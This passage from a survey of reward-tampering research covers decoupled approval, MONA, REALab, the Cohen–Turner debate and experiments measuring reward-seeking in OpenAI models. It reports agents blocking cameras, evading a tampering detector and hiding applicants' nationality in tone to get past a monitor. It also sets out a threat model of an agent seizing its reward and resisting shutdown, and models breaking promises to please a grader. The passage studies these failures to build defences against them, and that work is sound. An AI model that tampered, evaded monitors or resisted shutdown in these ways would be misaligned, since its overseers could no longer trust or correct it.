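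Real corruption is seldom this arbitrary, so Everitt and colleagues also study an easier problem. In it, at most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. An agent that maximises observed reward can still do very badly, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt.

An agent that treats its readings only as evidence about the intended reward can do just as badly. It goes to the state whose reading best indicates a high intended reward, but it can't check whether that state is corrupt. The paper constructs cases with at most two corrupt states in which both agents' regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, out of a maximum of 1, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. Bayesian reasoning about the intended reward therefore isn't enough unless the agent can also cross-check its data.

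### Checking a state's reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets a reading of a state's reward only while it is in that state. If that reading is inflated, the agent has no reading from another state to check it against. With decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can also get a reading of another state's reward.

Suppose the house robot knows that at most one of its two rooms corrupts readings. If it can read each room's reward only from inside that room, its readings of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower leave three possibilities. Both readings may be right, the kitchen's reward may really be 1, or the shower's may really be 0. Now suppose it can read both rooms' rewards from either room, and it gets the same two readings each time. Either reading could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so the robot can conclude that both readings are right.

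Everitt and colleagues prove that, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the intended reward of every state for which it can get a reading from a state that is certainly safe or from more than 2q different states. If up to three states may be corrupt, seven readings are enough, because at least four will be correct and outnumber the false ones. When an agent plans with this information, its regret per step falls to zero over time.

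Some kinds of feedback fit these conditions better than others. A supervisor in the laboratory can evaluate a description of the shower while the robot is nowhere near it. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. Watching what a person does is less reliable, because a person's choices mostly reveal the value of places they could soon reach. In one example from the paper, all the evidence about a corrupt state comes from that state, and an agent that learns from human actions wrongly decides to stay there.

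The guarantee holds only if corruption comes from where the agent is and not from what it asks about. This assumption is reasonable for a wet sensor, but much less so for a supervisor with mistaken beliefs about showers, who would give the same wrong answer in every room. If every reading is wrong in the same way, cross-checking will not reveal the error.

### Choosing at random among good options

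An agent without a second source of feedback can still reduce its risk by optimising less aggressively. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its best options. In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues study, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, chooses one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and high rewards are plentiful in the paper's sense (for example, at least half the states have an intended reward of ½ or more). With N as the number of states, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), or about 0.968. At least 32 states meet it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one. Its regret per step is at most

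1 − (1 − √(q/N))² ≈ 0.06

Randomness helps because corrupt states are often the ones a maximiser would choose. But the random actions that many learning algorithms already take don't help if most actions lead to the corrupt state. A quantiliser instead chooses at random between destinations, so the number of routes to each one doesn't matter.

The paper tests this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has an intended reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles have a genuine reward of 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward of at most 0.03. A fair draw between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would average an intended reward of 0.72 with four goal tiles, 0.60 with two and 0.45 with one. The quantilisers came fairly close to that average with four goal tiles (0.67 to 0.77) and with two (0.50 to 0.62). With one goal tile,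 they averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the random draw alone can't explain this drop.

Quantilisation also needs honest options that score nearly as well as corrupt ones. In the boat-racing game, circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser could accept a slightly lower score and choose from many ways to win. But an agent that can write its own reward might score far more than any honest policy. A high threshold would then admit only policies that tamper, so the designers would have to set it much lower and hope that few of the policies above it tamper.

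In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so the paper's general version chooses between policies that earn their rewards from different states. Its guarantee is often weak, and it is impractical because it requires estimating the value of every policy.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

These results concern small environments in which an agent can visit every state. Kumar and colleagues built REALab to study tampering by neural networks that see a three-dimensional room and act in it. An agent's designer can use any kind of feedback, including rewards, demonstrations and ratings of actions, but all of it must pass through objects in the room.

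REALab stores each number as the distance between a base block and an offset block. To write a new number, the system moves the offset block to the right distance from the base block's original position. An agent that pushes the offset block corrupts only the next reading, but pushing the base block corrupts every reading from then on.

In one task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

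An agent trained on rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. An agent trained on ratings of each action collected apples until it came close to a block, which it picked up. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations left the blocks alone, although it could in principle have made its task easier by making the demonstrated action constant.

### Rating one action while taking another

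*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses REALab to test a form of decoupled feedback. The agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action in a given state. The supervisor takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so training can maximise each action's rating without considering later ratings. This removes the incentive to set up future opportunities to tamper, but the agent still benefits from an action that immediately corrupts its own rating.

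One solution is to have the supervisor rate each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose the delivery robot can either deliver a parcel, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the robot receives next:

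| Action carried out | Action rated | Supervisor's rating | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Deliver | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Deliver | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action that the robot carries out, so the robot receives 1 for delivering and 10 for tampering. Now suppose the supervisor instead rates an action chosen independently of the one the robot carries out, and the robot tampers a fraction p of the time. The average rating is then 1 + 10p for delivering and 10p for tampering, so delivering is rated 1 higher however often the robot tampers.

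The same cancellation occurs in policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly. Let k be the rated action, π(k) the probability the policy gives it, and δ(k) the supervisor's rating. Each update is proportional to the received rating times ∇ log π(k), the change in the parameters that makes k more likely. If corruption adds c to the rating, the expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

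The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on the action carried out, which the agent drew independently of k. The average of ∇ log π(k) is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption therefore doesn't affect the expected update, although it still adds noise to individual updates.

The counterfactual oracle relies on a similar separation, since it never trains on an answer that people have read. Decoupled approval doesn't need to hide anything, but it needs the strong assumption that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the supervisor rates.

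Suppose instead that the robot tampers by persuading the supervisor that tampering is good, which adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. The average received rating is 10p for tampering and 1 for delivering, so training favours tampering once the robot does it more than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. They suspect their method can tolerate these actions if the agent rarely chooses them, as this example also suggests, but leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

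The action the agent takes and the action it asks about can also become correlated, unnoticed, as the policy changes during training. Whenever the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so high readings tend to coincide with questions about tampering. In decoupled Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating, this can make tampering look better than it is.

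Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. They ran a two-action test 100 times. With the correction, the learned values favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. This happened in 15% of runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval.

### Results with and without decoupling

In the Unlock Door task, Uesato and colleagues count an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differs from the supplied feedback by more than 10. Their main results are:

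| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

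The agent with a secure channel gains nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matches that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from approval alone, because agents that maximise each rating separately don't seek out the blocks. Decoupling removes much of the remaining tampering.

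When designers penalise tampering directly, an agent can learn to evade detection. The tampering detector, a neural network, caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each one slightly, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The benefit of decoupling depends on the task. In 1,000 small random environments, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the approver's own intended reward in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%. In a second REALab task, every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. That task's supervisor had learned to give tampering low ratings, whereas the one in Unlock Door did not take tampering into account.

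The supervisor in these experiments was another neural network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards, so its ratings were very accurate. Each result averages only two training runs, and most runs took about 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise. The results support the claim about incentives but don't show that people could give ratings this accurate. Decoupling may make a supervisor's job harder, because they have to imagine the effects of an action that the agent doesn't take.

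### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply approval to language models and give up decoupling. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step i with the current reward and all later ones:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA credits it with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

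The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps. Suppose the delivery robot disables the complaints form on Monday and dumps parcels in the stairwell for the rest of the week. In ordinary training, the good ratings later in the week reinforce what it did on Monday. Under MONA, training reinforces disabling the form only if the overseer thinks on Monday that doing so is useful. It is enough that the overseer sees no benefit in this first step, even if they don't recognise the plan.

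In terms of causal influence diagrams, an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action sound sensible.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of them use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two-step episodes. Both training methods get the same feedback and differ only in how they assign credit.

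In the programming environment, the model first writes ten test cases and then writes code that must pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the whole task. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, for instance by giving all of them the same expected output, so that trivial code would pass. This model got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. This pattern held over ten training runs for each method. The starting conditions were somewhat artificial, because the prompt left room for improvement by telling the model that it was a bad programmer.

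In the loan environment, the model rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

The ordinarily trained model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

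The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned the model reward, but the model still hid it. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, the agent can tamper with a sensor. It should push one of two boxes on a grid into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2 points. This increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

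Here the approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task properly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead could fail at the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance, but an even longer one brought back the tampering. Some horizon in between gave good results even with a lot of noise. The researchers could find it easily because they knew what tampering would look like, but designers of a real system may not know this.

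### Approval without outcomes

An overseer could judge an action better by seeing what it leads to, but this can bring the problem back. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each application summary the model wrote to a frozen copy of the model and based their approval on the copy's decision. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to coordinate with the copy by again putting nationality into the tone of its summaries, which the copy responded to.

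Better predictors can also cause problems. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well each loan decision would score, traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high score without disclosing the signal. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good for the score. At the extreme, an overseer who watches every episode to its end and gives the results as approval has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

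This restriction conflicts with another idea for improving feedback. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. This should reduce flattery, because an answer that merely sounds pleasant looks worse once its results are visible. But it lets the agent gain by influencing the simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues, who discuss the proposal, would rather keep outcomes out of the approval and deal with flattery in other ways.

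### What the overseer has to understand

Withholding outcomes limits an agent to plans whose value its overseer can see in advance. Against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because a human overseer wouldn't have approved of it. In Go, missing the move would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is flawed, a move nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and the overseer can't tell which.

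For this reason, the paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. Its authors thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems. An agent trained by MONA could still exceed human ability, because judging a proposed action is often easier than thinking of it, but how far depends on the overseer.

The overseer's mistakes matter in both methods. The proofs for decoupled approval assume that approval is accurate, while MONA can tolerate an overseer who misses a danger, as long as they don't mistake it for a benefit. Suppose the delivery robot proposes replacing the complaints form with one that "filters out spam", and the filter would also delete real complaints. An overseer who approves the change reinforces the first step of the tampering plan, even though that step is never rewarded for the better ratings that follow.

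### When one action is enough

Both methods also depend on what counts as a single action. If the robot's actions are small movements, it needs many of them to reach the scoring computer, and approval gives it little reason to start. If one action is an instruction to another program, such as "fix the problem with my ratings", that program might carry out the whole attack. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve high-level actions like this, because people find them easier to rate. They see this as a reason to add decoupling, which can remove the benefit of a single tampering action if the tampering affects every rating in the same way.

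MONA has no defence of this kind. In the programming environment, the model could have cheated in the second step alone, by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They acknowledge that a strongly superhuman system might need very short steps and that nobody knows how short.

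Decoupling has a weakness here, because one action may affect all later ratings. If the robot replaces every rating with the same number, the ratings carry no information about any action. If it wins over the supervisor, it may change the ratings in its favour, and independent sampling no longer cancels the effect. Feedback from a supervisor the robot can't reach would help, but the designers would have to arrange it before the robot acts.

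As with tamper-proof objectives, training that never rewards tampering might still produce an agent that tampers. Richard Ngo has questioned the value of myopic training because a model may learn on its own to optimise for something, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't rule this out.

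## Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Tamper-proof objectives and decoupled feedback both address the worry that an agent trained on reward will pursue it by any means that work. Two works disagree about whether training produces such an agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that under certain assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent will take control of its own reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on reward usually produces agents that care about other things, such as the task the reward was for.

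Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The delivery robot would be a reward optimiser if it would rather write points into its log and leave the parcels in the van than deliver the parcels on a day when the log wasn't working.

### The box and the camera

Cohen's thought experiment assumes that measurement is perfect. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to improve the world.

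In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two explanations the agent could give for its past rewards:

distal model: reward = the number on the box

proximal model: reward = the number the camera sees

Both explanations fit all the data until something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the distal model is wrong. The agent will receive 1, because the reward arrives through the camera.

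The designers might try to rule out the proximal model in training by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button to signal that this reward doesn't count. But the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This explanation is slightly more complicated than the old one and fits the data just as well. Cohen wants researchers to study whether enough such tests could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider plausible.

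### The six assumptions

The argument needs six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward against people.
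6. It can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it's possible to win.

The first four lead to the test with the paper, and the last two lead from there to disaster.

A small calculation shows how assumptions 2 to 4 work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly, would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, and would lose 6 points by running the test. If it gives the proximal model probability q and has m steps left, the test is worthwhile when

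q × 0.4 × m > 6

At q = 1%, the test is worth running only if more than 1,500 steps remain. If q is one in a billion, the threshold is 15 billion steps. An agent with a short enough horizon, such as five steps, has no reason to run the test even if it is certain of the proximal model.

The argument for tampering depends most on assumptions 1 and 3. Assumption 1 is that the agent's choices depend on what it thinks produces reward, which Turner disputes. Whether assumption 3 holds depends on the agent's task. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its task can add the proximal model with little extra complexity.

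The argument for disaster depends most on assumption 5. Cohen has proposed a design meant to violate it, in which the agent and its operator share a sealed room. The agent can only display text to the operator, and it optimises only the reward it gets before the door opens. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates assumption 2. It judges every plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, which should deter it from untried plans.

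### Why the agent would guard the camera

Once the agent accepts the proximal model and tapes a sheet of paper over the lens, it has full reward and can only lose it, like the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box. If it cares about reward over a long period, it has reason to stop people from removing the paper or switching the agent off. When the interviewers asked why it wouldn't just rewrite the memory cell that stores its reward, Cohen replied that it might, but that it would still have to stop people from resetting the cell the next day.

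Cohen expects the agent to keep making its reward more secure, past any reasonable level. It would gain by raising its chance of a million years of full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, and nothing in its objective discourages it from using energy to do this, even though people would need the same energy to grow food. It might even build defences against comets. Cohen describes the result in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* as an "ever-more-secure fortress" for the agent's sensors.

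If an agent too weak to win this contest started it, people would notice and shut the agent down. A weak agent that understood this would leave the camera alone, so its good behaviour is little evidence against the argument.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner starts from the fact that reward strengthens whatever led to it. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens things like recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but knowing this gives it no motive to press the button, because none of the decisions that training strengthened were aimed at pressing it.

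One counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim for reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

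Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that these proofs assume the agent has explored thoroughly. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so a practical agent will leave most actions untried, and tampering may be one of them.

Turner also expects an agent to protect the values it has already acquired. A robot that cares about clean streets can predict that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button instead, and that the streets would then stay dirty, so it has a reason not to press it. He thinks that capable agents will probably care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but that it won't be their main motive.

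### An action with a one-in-a-million chance

A simple case of policy-gradient training shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that in each episode the delivery robot either delivers, for a reward of 1, or tampers, for a reward of 10. It starts out tampering with probability p = 0.000001. Its policy has one parameter, θ, the logarithm of the odds of tampering. After each episode, training changes θ by

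0.1 × (reward − baseline) × (1 − p) if the robot tampered

−0.1 × (reward − baseline) × p if it delivered

The baseline is the algorithm's learned estimate of the reward, which is 1 here. A delivery's reward equals this baseline, so it leaves θ unchanged. The robot has about a 1% chance of tampering at least once in 10,000 episodes, so in about 99 out of 100 training runs it learns nothing about tampering.

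If the robot does tamper, θ rises by about 0.9, which multiplies the odds of tampering by about 2.5, but the robot is still very unlikely to tamper again soon. With the baseline held at 1, tampering becomes more likely than delivering after about 16 successful attempts, which take about 1.7 million episodes on average. More than half of those episodes pass before the first attempt.

The update always favours tampering when averaged over everything the robot might do, which is what people mean when they say that training selects for reward. But the robot can learn only from experiences it has had, and most runs never include tampering. Both descriptions of training are correct, and because tampering is so rare, they lead to different predictions for any run of ordinary length.

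The gap closes quickly if the robot explores more. If its designers make it choose at random among 100 actions in 1% of episodes, it tampers about once in 10,000 episodes, so 16 attempts take at most about 160,000 episodes. The gap also closes if tampering earns a much larger reward. With a reward of 1,000, a single attempt raises θ by about 100 and makes tampering almost certain from then on, unless the algorithm limits the size of an update. To avoid this, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

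Random exploration is much less likely to find tampering that takes several steps. If the tampering requires five unusual actions in a row, and the robot has a 1% chance of taking each one, it will complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts.

### When the agent already knows about reward

An agent with general knowledge can discover how to tamper with its reward without stumbling on it by chance. A language model has read about reward functions and test scripts before its reinforcement learning begins. If it finds the script that computes its score, it may work out what an edit would do without having tried one. Its initial chance of tampering might then be one in a thousand per episode, and it would probably tamper several times in the first 10,000 episodes.

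Habits learned on other tasks can have the same effect. Suppose part of θ reflects a general tendency, across all tasks, to do whatever raises the score. If exploiting loopholes in other tasks raises this part by 7, the odds of tampering grow about 1,100-fold, from one in a million to about one in 900, even though the model has never tampered.

Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models. He has since said that reward optimisation seems more likely to him than it did then, because these models already know about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a system into a reward optimiser.

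### Cohen's replies

Asked about Turner's essay, Cohen gave an example that avoids the word "reward". An agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few rounds what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It may be able to interfere with anything it observes. Similarly, an assistant that aims to hear "perfect, that's great" could play those words into its own microphone.

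This reply shows that a capable agent has to use feedback to learn new tasks, but not that it will value the feedback more than the tasks. People learn a new game by watching the score, but most wouldn't think they had won if they edited the score file.

Cohen would describe such people as having a strong bias towards the distal model. In his terms, an agent that is certain reward comes only from winning at chess is the same as an agent that just wants to win at chess. The dispute is therefore partly about words and partly about whether agents that do varied work in the real world would have so strong a bias. Cohen doubts they would, because an agent that dismisses reasonable explanations without testing them will also perform badly in other ways. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

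Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that can test people only in situations that have actually occurred. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks before they existed and favour policies that used them. In the same way, it could train a robot on imagined episodes of tampering. The one-in-a-million calculation wouldn't apply to this robot, because it could learn about tampering without ever doing it.

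### Agents that plan and keep learning

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without a model that predicts the results of its actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

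An agent that plans with a model can consider tampering before trying it. If it ranks plans by predicted reward, as the ordinary reward maximiser on the rocks-and-diamonds grid did, it will favour successful tampering from the start. Turner agrees about the extreme case of AIXI, an idealised agent defined as a maximiser of predicted reward. He expects AIXI to seize control of its reward and kill anyone in the way, but doesn't think real training produces anything like it.

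*Reward Function Design* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes a different kind of planner, found in many agents, that rates plans with a learned value function. Training shapes this function to approximate the reward, but the two can differ on plans unlike any the agent has carried out, and an inventive agent will come up with many such plans. The delivery robot's value function might give a low rating to writing points into the log, because the robot has only ever received points when parcels were on doorsteps. The robot would then leave the log alone even if it could predict exactly what the edit would do.

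This protection may not last if the robot continues to learn. If it once writes to the log by accident and receives reward, training raises the value of plans that end with points in the log. The robot can then search for such plans deliberately, including ones it has never tried, so it may need far fewer accidents than the policy-gradient robot, which has to discover each method separately by chance.

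*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents that stop learning before deployment from those that learn while they act. Cohen's test with the sheet of paper affects future behaviour only if the agent can still learn from the result. Freezing the network's parameters doesn't completely prevent such learning, because a model can still draw conclusions from what it saw earlier in an episode.

Turner and Cohen both expect a narrowly trained chess program to aim at winning and an explicit maximiser of predicted reward to tamper. They disagree about the agents in between, which learn a policy from reward and then reason well about the world. Cohen expects these agents to test where their reward comes from and then take control of it. Turner expects them to pursue the things that accompanied reward in training, with reward itself as a weaker motive. Planning agents that keep learning are the hardest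 case for Turner's view, because they can think of tampering without discovering it through exploration and can learn from a single success.

Showing that an agent doesn't want reward wouldn't rule out tampering, because the agent could have other reasons to tamper. Quintin Pope remarks in Turner's essay that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. The agents on the rocks-and-diamonds grid that protected their current reward function had the same motive.

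### Which motives does training favour?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) takes a more general approach. It describes an AI as a collection of patterns that gain influence when the behaviour they produce does well in training. A motivation is a pattern that pushes the AI towards actions expected to lead to a particular result. It can be as modest as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one, an example given by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the model.

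On this account, three delivery robots with very different motives could all do well in training. One wants reward, another has a collection of habits for dealing with parcels and doors, and a third has an unrelated long-term goal and delivers parcels so that the company will keep using it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that such agents may behave very differently once deployed. It also says that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

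Training on reward could also produce an agent that wants something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that leads directly to good training performance, and that other goals share these advantages. For example, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes an AI that wants training to reinforce each of its actions. If an engineer announces that tonight's log won't be used for training, a robot that wants a high score still has a reason to inflate the log, but a robot that wants reinforcement does not.

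*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask when a rare habit of reasoning about reward will spread. In each environment,

average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the share of episodes in which the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward in those episodes, and l is its average reward in the others. The habit of reasoning about reward becomes more common while s is greater than l, at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l). When p is tiny, nearly every episode improves the model's skill specific to the environment, which raises l. In a single environment, l may therefore overtake s before the habit spreads much.

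Training on many environments can change the result. If the habit of seeking reward carries over between environments and the specific skills don't, every environment strengthens the habit, while each skill has to develop separately. In the model, reward-seeking then wins out over the specific skills once the number of environments passes a threshold, which is higher if the habit is rarer at the start. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments showed the same pattern.

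The model assumes that reward-seeking gives better results at first and that it transfers well, so it doesn't show that either is true of real systems. A commenter also pointed out that skills such as arithmetic transfer well without involving reward-seeking. The post warns against taking the details seriously and proposes measuring these quantities in language models.

### Separating the score from the task

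An experiment can distinguish motives only when they lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known early case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. This fits Turner's view that agents come to pursue things that were merely correlated with reward.

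Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a test for language models. They measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward:

1. They write two matching sets of documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
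2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies a coding task that tempts the model to break an explicit promise to its supervisor in order to finish.

A model that follows the grader will break more promises after reading the first set than after reading the second, and one that follows the leadership will do the opposite. A model that ignores both should break about the same number after either set.

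The researchers could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. A model that wants a good score has good reason to do this if it thinks the test rewards loyalty to users.

They tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The figures give the share of trials in which each copy broke its promise:

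| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents, so their main effect was to make it keep its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

A second experiment used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader increasingly often as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that training simply made the model more responsive to anything in the documents.

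The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

These results are evidence against the idea that reward-related motives stay weak during training, at least for this run of o3. They don't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the researchers' definition covers both. They also don't show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, since a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task.

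One transcript comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader would reward even ones. A late checkpoint deliberately gave an even number to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often the model does this. Even here, the model did not tamper with the grader.

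## Do learning systems change people or data to make their task easier?

A learning system can gain by changing the people it serves, even if it never touches its grader. Suppose a news site shows a reader one article a day and earns a reward of 1 for each click. She clicks on gardening articles 50% of the time and on angry political ones 40% of the time. But an angry article today makes her more interested in them, and raises the chance that she clicks on another one tomorrow to 90%. The expected clicks over two days are:

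gardening, then gardening: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

angry, then angry: 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3

Training on the two-day total therefore favours the angry articles. The reader really does click more often, so the site hasn't falsified its score the way it would by running a program that clicked on its own articles.

The site can also make its predictions more accurate on average by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The delivery robot's punctuality improved in the same way once the top-floor residents stopped using it.

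*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome. A system that warns drivers of collisions, for example, is meant to change its own data by making collisions rarer. The news site's designers, however, wanted better recommendations for the readers they already had.

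### Giving up reward today for an easier tomorrow

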